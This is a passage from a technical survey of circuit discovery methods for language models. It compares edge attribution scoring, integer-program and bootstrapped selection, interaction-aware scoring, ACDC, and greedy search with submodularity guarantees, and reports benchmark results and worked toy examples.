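The program found circuits with higher total scores, but they were only slightly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that this is because EAP-IG scores are too far from each edge's "ground truth" importance, and that the program could achieve its full benefit with better scores.

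The way the procedures use the scores supports this explanation. Top-k and greedy selection depend only on the order of the scores, so cubing every score would leave their choices unchanged. The integer program adds scores together, so it also depends on their sizes. It might include a weak connecting edge to reach a strong one, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how strong the strong edge really is.

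*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that EAP scores explain only about 27% of the variation in exact patching effects on a task with Python docstrings, and argues that EAP still finds good circuits because ranking matters more than magnitude. A solver that also relies on the magnitudes is more affected by errors in them. This is less of a problem for EAP-IG, whose scores correlate much better with exact effects. An exact solver is also better at finding the sets with the highest total scores, and the scores are especially likely to overestimate the effects of those sets.

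Interaction between edges is a second explanation, and it would apply even if every score were exact. The idea of a ground-truth importance assumes that an edge is worth the same in every circuit. In the network with heads A and B, the input edge to B was worth 0.9 in the full model but at most 0.1 in a two-edge circuit. Mueller and colleagues found that exact edge patching selected worse circuits than EAP-IG on both Qwen tasks, which is consistent with this explanation, although they suggest that using fewer examples for exact patching may have contributed.

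In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt. On the indirect-object task with 1,000 edges, EAP-IG circuits recovered less than half of GPT-2 small's performance on a single prompt, while a circuit from the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance on that dataset. For astronomy questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 of the model's 386,713 edges to beat a random selection.

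Wu and Barez blame both noisy gradients and the combined effects of edges. More integration steps didn't help, which they take as a sign that refining single-edge scores is not enough. The result is only partial evidence that edges interact, because more steps approximate the integral more accurately but don't turn an EAP-IG score into an exact patching effect.

They also found that when the circuit built from a prompt's own scores failed, a circuit built from scores on a paraphrase could still work well on the original prompt. A method that samples several candidate circuits and keeps the best needed an average of only 1.3% of the edges to recover about 60% of the model's performance on a question from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Small faithful circuits therefore existed, but ranking edges by their scores on the prompt had missed them.

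Nikankin and colleagues ran the integer program only on EAP-IG scores. Running it on exact patching scores would help separate the two explanations, and GPT-2 small is small enough to make this practical. If total scores rose but faithfulness didn't, estimation error couldn't be the cause.

### Scores that change with the sample

An edge's score is an average over prompts, so it depends on the prompts sampled. When Nikankin and colleagues computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small changed sign at least once on the indirect-object task, as did 6.5% in Qwen on multiple choice. These figures exclude edges with an average score of practically zero. Ranking by signed score would keep an edge that changes sign on some samples and avoid it on others.

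Their bootstrapping filter draws τ samples of the original size with replacement, scores every edge on each one, and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each edge's scores. It keeps the edge only if the interval

μ ± 1.96·σ/√τ

lies entirely on one side of a threshold. Nikankin and colleagues call this a 95% confidence interval, but it is narrower than that. The standard deviation across bootstrap samples already estimates the uncertainty of the score. Dividing it by √τ gives the uncertainty of the average over the bootstrap samples, which shrinks as one draws more samples from the same prompts. With τ = 10, the interval covers only about 0.62 standard deviations on each side, or roughly 46% of a normal distribution. The filter therefore lets through more unstable edges than its label suggests.

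Bootstrapping improved the greedy construction's CPR in all six settings, the most consistent gain in the study. But the number of samples could matter more than whether bootstrapping was used at all. On multiple choice in Qwen, CPR was 1.39 with five samples, 1.25 with ten and 1.08 with fifteen, compared with 1.24 without bootstrapping.

Bootstrapping also made CMD worse in four of the six settings, including an increase from 0.025 to 0.285 on the indirect-object task in Qwen. This counts against a suggestion in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that removing inconsistent edges helped bring the circuits closer to the whole model.

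Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) study this variation more broadly in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. For exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half its mean, while for EAP it often exceeded the mean. EAP thus adds substantial noise to effects that already differ between prompts.

An edge's average score can be reliable even if the score varies widely between prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error over 1,000 independent prompts is about 3% of the mean. But when several edges score near the cutoff, even a small change in the averages can change which edges top-k selects. Swapping one edge for another may also disconnect other edges, which pruning then removes.

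Méloux and colleagues repeated circuit discovery on 100 bootstrap samples for each task and measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared edges by the number in either circuit. The index averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks, a value at which two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average index of 0.80, or about 89% of edges shared. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose 0.8 under bootstrapping as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

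Some of this instability probably reflects how small the circuits were. When Méloux and colleagues compared different settings of the discovery method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits had between 3 and 33 edges. Swapping a single edge in a six-edge circuit gives a Jaccard index of only 0.71 with the original. Many of these circuits were also poor explanations of the model. On the indirect-object task, their answers differed from the full model's on 69% to 82% of prompts. Larger and more faithful circuits might be more stable.

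The selected circuit also depends on the pruning thresholds. *CIRCUS* (2026) prunes the graph for a single prompt with several thresholds and scores each edge by the fraction of the resulting circuits that contain it. An edge that appears in all of them is robust to those particular thresholds. The method doesn't limit the rate of false discoveries, and an edge that survives every threshold because of its high score may still duplicate another edge.

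### Standing on the benchmark

Nikankin and colleagues entered their methods in a 2025 shared task based on MIB. Another entry, from Mondorf and colleagues, kept the selection step simple and averaged the scores of EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, scored whole paths from input to output. These are the results for the settings that all three teams entered, with EAP-IG for comparison:

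| Method | CPR, GPT-2 indirect object | CPR, Qwen indirect object | CPR, Qwen multiple choice | CMD, GPT-2 indirect object | CMD, Qwen indirect object | CMD, Qwen multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integer program, ratio and bootstrapping | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Averaged scores | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
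| Path scores | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* concludes that the best method depends on the metric. Averaging scores raised CPR more than the integer program did in all three settings. On the indirect-object task, the integer program had the lowest CMD in Qwen and tied for the lowest in GPT-2 small.

Even these small gains over EAP-IG are partly an artefact of comparing results from different test sets. The shared task used a private test set, but the EAP-IG figures in its tables are those Mueller and colleagues reported for the public one. On the private set, they reported EAP-IG CPRs on the indirect-object task of 1.89 in GPT-2 small, 1.73 in Qwen and 3.03 in Gemma. The integer program's entry scored 1.89, 1.71 and 3.01, so it had no CPR advantage in these settings. In Llama-3.1 8B, its CPR on the same task was still higher than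 EAP-IG's (2.39 against 2.04), but its CMD on multiple choice was much worse (0.45 against 0.14).

Results are also hard to compare across papers. Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR of 2.49 for their greedy EAP-IG baseline in GPT-2 small, while Mueller and colleagues report 1.85 for EAP-IG on the same public test set. This gap is 40 times as large as the integer program's gain over the greedy baseline. Using greedy selection instead of top-k may explain some of it, but so may other differences in how the two teams built or evaluated the circuits.

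The path-scoring entry removes the message along one path while leaving all other routes intact, so its scores account for edges that depend on each other in series. MIB requires a score for each edge, so Brunello and colleagues added up the scores of all the paths through it. In the network with heads A and B, the nine paths through B score 0.1 each, so the edge from the input to B gets 0.9 again. The sum doesn't show that the edge is worth 0.9 only when all nine paths are present. Brunello and colleagues explain the poor results in Qwen differently. Qwen has more layers and therefore many more paths, and they think their search found too few of the relevant edges.

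Later work still largely treats selection as a matter of tuning. For each scoring method, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) uses validation data to choose between top-k and greedy selection, and between raw and absolute scores. The edge-level version of *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) was the top entry on the MIB leaderboard in September 2026, with an average score of 5.6. It learns its scores by patching everything outside the top-k set, so the scores already reflect joint effects when selection begins.

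A CPR of 5.6 would mean that the circuits had several times the full model's effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the method's released circuits of heads and MLP blocks with their own on twelve model-task combinations, and found that its higher CPR came mostly from overshooting the full model's effect. Its average CMD was about 0.92, while their method, which learns a ranking from the effects of patching whole sets of components, averaged 0.24. For comparison, MIB's random circuits, which consist of edges, have a CMD of around 0.7.

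## Scoring pairs and groups of components

A score for every pair of edges would separate the AND, OR and additive networks, which scores for single edges can't do. But the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small form about 528 million pairs and 5.7 trillion triples. At 1,000 patched runs per second, testing every pair on one prompt would take about six days, and testing every triple about 180 years.

Once pair scores are included, an edge's value depends on which other edges are in the circuit, so top-k selection no longer finds the circuit with the highest total score. Finding that circuit is NP-hard in general, even when all the pair scores are known. Practical methods therefore measure only a few pairs, assume that most interactions are zero, or learn from networks whose circuits are already known.

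### Re-ranking features near the cutoff

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, measure pairs only where the result could change the selection. Their method, FAP-Synergy, selects features instead of edges. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a trained stand-in for a model's MLP blocks that splits their work into hundreds of thousands of features, of which a few thousand are active on a given prompt. Each feature can write to several later layers. To choose K features for a prompt, the method takes these steps:

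1. Score each active feature by attribution, as in EAP, adding up its scores over all the places it writes to.
2. Put the features well above the cutoff in a core, and those near the cutoff in a boundary group.
3. For each boundary feature b, sample eight core features c and measure Syn(b,c) = M({b,c}) − M({b}) − M({c}), where M is how far the metric recovers from its baseline. This is the interaction of b and c, since M(∅) is zero.
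4. Take the median of the eight values, divide it by the partners' median individual effect, and replace a negative result with zero.
5. Add three times this number to the boundary feature's normalised attribution score, and re-rank.

The table compares FAP-Synergy with plain attribution ranking and with exact patching of one feature at a time. The numbers are KL divergences from the original model, so lower is better.

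| Model and task | Plain, K = 50 | FAP-Synergy, K = 50 | Exact patching, K = 50 | Plain, K = 100 | FAP-Synergy, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, docstrings | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B, docstrings | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

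With 50 features, FAP-Synergy beat plain ranking in all four settings, and on the indirect-object task it did about as well as plain ranking did with 75 features. With 100 or more features, it gained 0.01 or nothing. The 50-feature circuits still explained the behaviour poorly. On the indirect-object task, FAP-Synergy raised their faithfulness from 0.27 to 0.30 in Llama and from 0.29 to 0.34 in Gemma.

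Chen and colleagues suggest that the methods converge because a large budget already includes most of the meaningful features. That can't be the whole explanation at K = 100. Adding another 100 features lowered the divergence on the indirect-object task in Llama from 1.13 to 0.85, so useful features were still missing, and the synergy scores hardly helped to find them. It is also unclear how much of the gain at K = 50 depends on scoring pairs, because exact patching of single features did just as well in Gemma, although it took about 200 hours of computation instead of 24.

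The way the method summarises synergy may limit it. If a boundary feature matters only in combination with one core feature, at most one of its eight synergies is above zero, so the median is zero and the feature gets no bonus. Two boundary features that matter only together get no bonus either, because the method tests boundary features only against the core. And since negative values count as zero, a feature that duplicates part of the core gets no penalty. One rescued feature, which responds to words beginning with J, had a synergy of 0.156 with a feature for given names but −0.375 with a feature for the name "Jacob".

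### Learning interactions from random ablations

Instead of testing chosen pairs, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, switch off many random subsets of components and look for interactions in the results. They write the model's output f(S), with only the components in S switched on, as a sum over groups T:

f(S) = Σ c(T) · (−1)^|S∩T|,

where |S∩T| is the number of members of T that are on. The coefficients of single components describe their average effects, and those of larger groups describe interactions. For the three two-edge networks they are:

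| Coefficient | AND | OR | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge a | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Edge b | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Both edges | +1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |

A linear fit to random subsets recovers only the first two rows, so it produces the same tie as EAP-IG, and the third row breaks that tie.

The number of groups doubles with each added component, so ProxySPEX assumes that nearly all the coefficients are close to zero. It fits gradient-boosted trees to the measurements. These are small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the coefficients from the trees and keeps the largest.

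Trees split on one component at a time, so they find an interaction easily only if some of its members also matter alone or in smaller groups. Butler and colleagues found this pattern in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When they dropped one member from an important group, the remaining group was also important more than 80% of the time. But those were groups of words and image patches, and attention heads may behave differently. XOR lacks the pattern because its single-edge coefficients are zero. In simulations with five-way interactions and no smaller ones, the trees performed poorly.

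To choose components, ProxySPEX converts the coefficients into values v(R) that a circuit earns only if it contains every member of group R. In the AND network, v is 0 for each edge and 1 for the pair. In the OR network, it is 1 for each edge and −1 for the pair. An integer program then maximises

Σ v(R) · y(R),

where y(R) is 1 if the circuit contains all of R and 0 otherwise. The constraints y(R) ≤ y(i) for every member i, and Σ y(i) ≤ |R| − 1 + y(R), enforce this meaning. The program can therefore see that two AND edges are worth keeping together and that a second OR edge adds nothing, which a program based on single-edge scores can't.

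Butler and colleagues used the method to prune attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the model on US history questions from MMLU. They worked with three layers (96 heads) at a time, from the beginning, middle or end of the model. For each group of layers, they measured accuracy on 120 questions with 5,000 random subsets of heads, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They fitted both ProxySPEX and LASSO, a linear regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and used each fit to decide which heads to keep.

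On the other 111 questions, the heads that ProxySPEX kept gave higher accuracy than those that LASSO kept, in all three groups of layers and at every number of heads tested. They also did better than the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. Both fits used the same kind of measurements, so this is fairly direct evidence that modelling interactions improved the selection. However, the test was small and covered only one subject, and a single question changes accuracy by almost a percentage point.

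The fitted coefficients also indicate that interactions between heads, especially heads in the same layer, accounted for a much larger share of the variation in the last three layers than in the first three. Part of the within-layer interaction may come from the procedure, which scales up a layer's remaining heads to compensate for those that are off. If half the heads are off, it doubles the output of the others, so a head's effect depends on how many others in its layer are on. The scaling is the same at every depth, however, so it doesn't by itself explain why the share is larger in later layers.

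Nobody has shown that this would work for the edges of a whole model. The 5,000 runs are about 8n·log₂ n for n = 96 heads. The same formula gives 3.9 million runs for GPT-2 small's edges, which is far fewer than the number of pairs but still takes a lot of compute. Random subsets also keep about half of the components, while a circuit small enough to read might keep 1%, so the fit would have to extrapolate far beyond its data.

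### Learning from circuits that are already known

Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), the method in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trains one graph neural network to identify circuit edges in many different models. GCL turns every edge of the computation graph into a node, and two nodes are neighbours if one's edge leads into a component and the other's leads out of the same component. Each node starts with the clean and corrupted messages on its edge, the gradient at the receiver and some related vectors. The network then uses message passing, which repeatedly updates each node's representation with information from its neighbours. GCL produces one score per edge, but that score can depend on what the surrounding edges carry.

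The argument for this design rests partly on a formula for two edges that enter the same input. If patching changes their messages by small amounts δ₁ and δ₂, their interaction is approximately

δ₁ᵀQδ₂,

where Q contains the second derivatives of the metric with respect to that input. This is a pair term from the second-order expansion, but at a given token position Q is the same for every pair of edges into that input, so a network could learn one rule and reuse it. GPT-2 small has 445 such inputs, counting queries, keys and values separately, and about 1.6 million pairs of edges share one. That is only 0.3% of all pairs. The formula doesn't cover edges in series, and if the term is zero, the leading interaction may be of third or higher order.

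Training requires examples with known circuits. The study used small transformers trained to carry out known programs, with 25 for training and model selection and 16 held out for testing. It measured edge AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. GCL reached a median of 0.946 on the held-out cases. A version without message passing, which scores each edge only from its own features, reached 0.926.

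The gap was wider when circuits could be no larger than the true ones. Median precision, the share of chosen edges that were correct, was 0.534 with message passing and 0.381 without it. Median recall, the share of the true circuit found, was 0.462 with it and 0.300 without it. Even so, plain EAP did better than GCL on both measures, and EAP-IG had a higher median AUROC than GCL.

Message passing clearly helped, but not necessarily by capturing interactions. It also lets GCL learn that circuit edges tend to connect to one another, which would improve the scores even in a network where all effects add. The test networks may have had little interaction to capture, since most similar compiled programs have practically none. They are also much simpler than a language model, with no normalisation layers and at most 1,520 edges.

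### How much the surrounding network matters

The effect of patching a path can change when other parts of the network are patched too. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) measured this for complete paths from input to output. They defined a path's contribution as the product of the slopes along it, integrated as the input moves from a baseline to its actual value. The contributions of all paths add up exactly to the change in the output.

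Their toy network computes a + b − ab, the same formula as the OR network. Each input has a direct path to the output and another through a neuron that helps to compute the product. With both inputs at 1, the four paths have these effects:

| Path | Contribution | Effect of removing it alone | Effect of keeping it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b, direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, through the product | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
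| b, through the product | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Only the contributions add up to the correct output of 1. But like an EAP-IG score, each −0.5 is just the average of a path's removal and restoration effects.

Liu and colleagues then took the 100 strongest paths from one neuron in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and patched each path in 3,001 contexts. Most of these contexts set a random selection of the other neurons in that neuron's layer to their baseline values. A path's effect often varied widely between contexts, but its contribution was, by comparison, close to the effect of removing it from the intact network.

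The effects of patching large groups of paths were more predictable. Patching all of the neuron's positive paths, all of its negative paths, or all 16,384 together had nearly the effect predicted by summing their contributions. This is encouraging for large groups, but a circuit contains a small selection of paths through many neurons. Opposing contributions also cancelled about three times as strongly among paths as among edges, so keeping only some paths from a group can have a large effect even if the whole group has almost none. The study did not test language models.

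### Effects that need three components

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) measured interactions within groups of three features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. He removed features singly, in pairs and in threes, then divided the joint effect on later features by the sum of the individual effects, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the effects add. An earlier study of 20 pairs had found a median ratio of 0.74. For seven triplets of features from the same biological pathway, the average was 0.59. Of 5,000 effects on later features, only 7 were larger than the sum of the individual effects.

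Kendiukhov describes the low ratios as redundancy and the near absence of larger joint effects as a lack of synergy, and concludes that the model has no gates that need several of these features at once. The two-edge networks suggest a different reading. In the AND network, removing both edges has the same effect as removing one, so the ratio is 0.5. In the OR network, only removing both has any effect, so the joint effect is larger than the sum of the individual effects. Features that depend on one another would therefore be expected to give ratios below 1 under removal, while backups would push the ratio above 1.

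Pair scores also don't fully predict the triplets' joint effects. The pairwise ratios within the triplets averaged 0.75, so a pair's joint effect fell short of the sum of its features' separate effects by a quarter on average. Because every feature belongs to two of the three pairs, pair terms alone would predict a shortfall of half and a three-way ratio of 0.50. The measured ratio was 0.59, which implies a three-way term that the pair measurements don't include.

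A chain of three edges is the simplest case where pair scores fail. If F = abc, restoring any one or two edges has no effect, so every pair interaction measured from the corrupted run is zero. In the clean run, removing any one edge lowers F by 1, and each pair term reduces the predicted loss by 1. The predicted loss from removing all three edges is therefore 3 − 3 = 0, but the true loss is 1. The indirect-object circuit contains such chains, which run through the S-inhibition heads and the name movers.

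ProxySPEX can represent a three-way term like this one, and would probably find it, because all the smaller groups in the chain also have nonzero coefficients. But none of the methods bounds the joint error of the final circuit. ProxySPEX measures how well its fit predicts performance on random subsets on average, but its integer program favours subsets whose performance the fit overestimates. Path contributions have a guaranteed total over all paths, but not over the few a circuit keeps. FAP-Synergy and GCL only rank features or edges, so they make no prediction of F(S) to check.

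## Adding or removing one edge at a time and measuring again

An edge's effect depends on which other edges are in the circuit, so a search can measure effects again after every change. It can start from the full model and remove edges, or start from an empty circuit and add them. Each measurement applies to the current circuit and takes a forward pass.

### ACDC

The best-known search of this kind is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It starts from the full graph, with a threshold τ, and works as follows:

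1. Sort the components from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, take the incoming edges one at a time. Corrupt the edge, keep all the edges removed so far corrupted as well, and run the model.
3. If the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

ACDC tests each edge once and never returns to it, even though later removals can make a kept edge unnecessary.

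The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but it doesn't usefully limit the total. The divergence starts at zero, so after r removals it is the sum of r changes, each less than τ. With τ = 0.01 and 32,000 removals, this guarantees only that the divergence is below 320, so one still has to measure the final circuit.

The early case for ACDC was that it could rediscover circuits people had found by hand. On the greater-than task, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier manual work had found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in the known circuit. Conmy and colleagues wrote that circuit out as 262 edges, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of it. The 68-edge run used the difference in probability between right and wrong years as its metric. Across a range of thresholds, ACDC's area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect recovery) was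 only 0.46 with that metric, compared with 0.85 with KL divergence. The 68-edge circuit is therefore a poor guide to how ACDC did at other thresholds.

Direct measurement can still produce much better circuits than gradient scores. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy in models with more than 160 million parameters, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%.

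ACDC needs one forward pass per tested edge, or at most 32,491 for each batch of prompts in GPT-2 small. Scoring every edge by exact patching takes the same number, so ACDC takes earlier removals into account without extra passes. But exact patches can run in parallel, while each ACDC test depends on the previous decision. ACDC also has to run again for each threshold, although one set of exact scores is enough to select circuits of every size. In 2023, an ACDC run on the indirect-object task took eight minutes on an A100 GPU, using a smaller graph that didn't separate each head's query, key and value. Runs that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours.

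### Order, threshold and negative heads

The user chooses the order in which ACDC tests a component's incoming edges. By default, ACDC starts with later layers and, within each layer, with higher-numbered heads. On a task that requires repeating earlier text, Conmy and colleagues got better results by going through each layer's heads in the opposite order. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports that this order significantly affects how well ACDC identifies circuits.

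Redundancy is one reason the order of testing matters, because ACDC removes whichever duplicate it tests first. But with KL divergence, order can matter even when the effects of edges on the logits simply add up. For small changes in the logits, KL grows roughly with the square of the change. Suppose that removing any of five edges lowers the logit difference by 1, and that KL is 0.01 times the square of the total change. The first removal raises KL by 0.01, the second by 0.03, and a third would raise it by 0.05. With a threshold of τ = 0.04, ACDC removes the first two edges it tests and keeps the other three, although all five contribute equally.

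The same arithmetic can make ACDC discard negative heads. After those two removals, the logit difference is 2 too low and KL is 0.04. If the next edge comes from a head that lowers the logit difference by 1, removing it leaves the logit difference only 1 too low. KL falls to 0.01, so ACDC discards the edge even though the full model uses it.

If the metric is the logit difference, removing such an edge normally counts as an improvement. In Conmy and colleagues' experiments, ACDC did not find the negative name movers at any threshold with this metric. With KL, it found them only at very low thresholds. One such run, with τ at about 0.004, kept 443 of 32,923 edges, including edges from many heads outside the hand-built circuit.

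Another option is to match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it, but Conmy and colleagues found this unstable. In one run of an early version of ACDC, the circuit's logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the hand-built circuit. Under a matching rule, the same edge would count as helpful when the circuit's logit difference was below the target and harmful when it was above.

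### Adding edges compared with removing them

ACDC keeps or removes each edge in turn without comparing it with the others, whereas a greedy search compares all the candidates at every step. Forward search adds the edge that raises F most, and backward search makes the removal that lowers F least. Three small networks show that neither search is always better.

The first network has the same setup as the earlier top-k example. Edges a and b are duplicates that contribute 0.6 whether one or both are present, c adds 0.4, and the circuit is limited to two edges. Top-k selected both duplicates, but forward search adds one, say a, then finds that b adds nothing more and correctly adds c.

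In the second example, a and b form an AND gate that contributes 0.8, and c adds 0.2. The circuit is again limited to two edges. Forward search adds c first, because a and b have no effect alone. Adding either a or b next then gives no gain. In backward search, removing a or b would lose 0.8 and removing c would lose only 0.2, so the search removes c and keeps the gate.

In the third example, edges b and c each carry half of a signal worth 1, and edge a carries 90% of each half. The circuit is limited to one edge. Forward search correctly picks a. Backward search removes a first, because b and c together carry the whole signal, and it ends with b or c, which carries only half the signal.

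| Network | Edges allowed | Forward search | Backward search | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates and c | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AND gate and c | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Overlapping signals | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the third signal were split among n edges instead of two, backward search would end with only 1/n of it.

Forward search has the same problem in most of a transformer as in the AND network. An edge into a head does nothing without an edge out of it, so almost every first addition has an effect of zero. One way around this is to add whole heads or other components, along with their connections.

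Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, ranked the attention heads by their individual effects, then went down the list and added each head that improved the accuracy of the circuit so far. This takes little compute, but it can reject a head because another head it depends on hasn't been added yet. Africa also notes that the method may leave out heads like the negative name movers.

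*LAWFUL* (2026) first adds the best available component, one at a time, until the circuit reaches a target share of the full effect, even if some additions gain nothing. It then tries removing components in eight random orders and keeps the smallest circuit that results. In the AND network, with a target of 0.8, it would add all three edges and then remove c. Trying several orders makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but doesn't guarantee the smallest possible circuit.

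Comparing all the candidates at every step is expensive. These are the numbers of runs needed to reach a circuit of 325 edges, or 1% of the graph, in GPT-2 small:

| Procedure | What each run measures | Runs per batch of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, then top-k | Loss from removing an edge from the full model | 32,491 |
| ACDC | Loss given the removals so far, once per edge | At most 32,491 |
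| Forward search | Gain given the additions so far, for every unused edge at every step | 10.5 million |
| Backward search | Loss given the removals so far, for every remaining edge at every step | 528 million |

At 1,000 runs per second, forward search would take about three hours and backward search about six days. The size of the circuit ACDC returns depends on its threshold, so getting exactly 325 edges could require repeating the search several times with different thresholds.

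### When forward search has a guarantee

Forward search is guaranteed to do fairly well if F meets two conditions. Let f(S) = F(S) − F(∅), so that the empty circuit has a value of zero. First, f must be monotone, which means that adding an edge never lowers it. Second, f must be submodular, which means that the gain from adding an edge never grows as other edges are added to the circuit. Nemhauser and colleagues showed in 1978 that k steps of forward search then reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best set of k edges. According to *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger share for all such functions unless P = NP.

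Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, extended this kind of guarantee to functions that are only approximately submodular. They were studying how to choose variables for a linear regression, but their measure applies to any non-negative function of sets. The submodularity ratio γ is the smallest value of

Σ over e in T of [ f(L ∪ {e}) − f(L) ] / [ f(L ∪ T) − f(L) ],

where L is a set of edges already chosen and T is a separate set of up to k edges that one might add. The numerator adds up the gains from adding the edges of T separately, and the denominator is the gain from adding them all at once. A function is submodular exactly when this ratio never falls below 1. If f is monotone, forward search reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value.

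The proof follows the gap between the search and the best set. Let G be the set chosen so far and O the best set of k edges. By the definition of γ, the separate gains from adding the missing members of O to G sum to at least

γ · [ f(G ∪ O) − f(G) ] ≥ γ · [ f(O) − f(G) ].

The inequality uses monotonicity. At most k members are missing, so adding at least one of them closes at least γ/k of the remaining gap. Forward search takes the largest gain available, so each step multiplies the gap by at most 1 − γ/k. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − γ/k)^k · f(O), which is at most e^(−γ) · f(O). With γ = 1, this gives the 1978 result.

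For two edges added to an empty circuit, the ratio is 1 − (interaction / joint effect). The duplicates have a ratio of (0.6 + 0.6)/0.6 = 2. Once one is in place, adding the other has no effect, and the ratio is 0/0, which counts as 1 under the convention in *Transductive Active Learning* (2024). Adding a single edge that has an effect always gives a ratio of 1, so γ is 1 for this network and the 63% guarantee holds. For the AND gate, the ratio is (0 + 0)/0.8 = 0, so γ is 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee. For a weaker gate where each edge alone recovers 30% of the joint effect, γ is 0.6 and the guarantee is 45%.

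The theorem is of little use for circuits made of edges. An edge into a head and an edge out of it can form an AND gate, and one such pair is enough to reduce γ to zero. Monotonicity also fails, because negative heads lower the logit difference.

Even when γ might be positive, finding it requires checking every possible L and T. Checking only a sample of sets gives an upper bound on γ, equal to the lowest ratio found. For linear regression, Das and Kempe bounded γ from below using the smallest eigenvalue of the variables' covariance matrix, but a transformer's F has no such matrix.

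### Forward search over attention heads

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) applied forward search to attention heads in Pythia-410M and tested whether the theorem's conditions held. One of their prompts has 50 Bs, 150 Cs and 50 As, and its counterpart has 150 Bs, 50 Cs and 50 As. In both, the model must then choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. Li and colleagues wanted to find the heads through which the change in counts shifts the model's preference.

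Their method first ranks all 384 heads by how much their direct contributions to the logit difference change with the counts, and keeps 192. It then tests each of these alone and keeps the best 48. Forward search builds a set of up to 12 heads from this pool, adding at each step the head that most improves the whole set's score. Half of the score measures how much of the count effect disappears when the heads' outputs are replaced with zero. The other half measures how closely the effect returns when they are replaced with the heads' average outputs from the other count.

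Ablating the selected sets removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the count effect, depending on the order of the symbols. The target was 85%, which one ordering reached with a single head and another missed even with all 12. With eight heads, forward search scored only 0.006 to 0.039 higher than ranking heads by direct contribution, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Only the largest difference has a confidence interval (0.015 to 0.065), because the other orderings each used a single fixed pair of prompts.

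Li and colleagues prove the 1 − e^(−γ) guarantee for a simpler score than the one their search maximises. The guarantee doesn't apply to the search's score because that score penalises overshooting, which the simpler one ignores. To see how the search's score behaves, they took two pools of eight heads for each ordering and measured all 256 subsets of each pool.

Between 17% and 31% of single-head additions lowered the score, so the score was not monotone. The lowest submodularity ratios ranged from −5.8 to −2.6. A negative ratio means that the heads' separate gains sum to a negative number, but adding the heads together gives a positive gain. These minimums may overstate the interactions, because the audit included joint gains as small as just over 0.001, and dividing by such a small number makes the ratio more extreme.

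Despite this, forward search came within 0.043 of the best score in every pool. Greedy search can still work well when the theorem's conditions fail, though without the guarantee. Li and colleagues caution that the result covers only these small pools and the data used for selection.

Screening greatly reduces the number of evaluations, each of which takes several batches of forward passes. Testing 192 heads alone and then choosing 12 from a pool of 48 means evaluating about 700 sets of heads, while a forward search over all 384 heads would evaluate about 4,500. But like single scores, screening can miss interactions. Two heads that work only as a pair have no effect when tested alone, so they can drop out before the search measures them together. Heads that act mainly through later heads may not pass the first stage, which counts only direct contributions.

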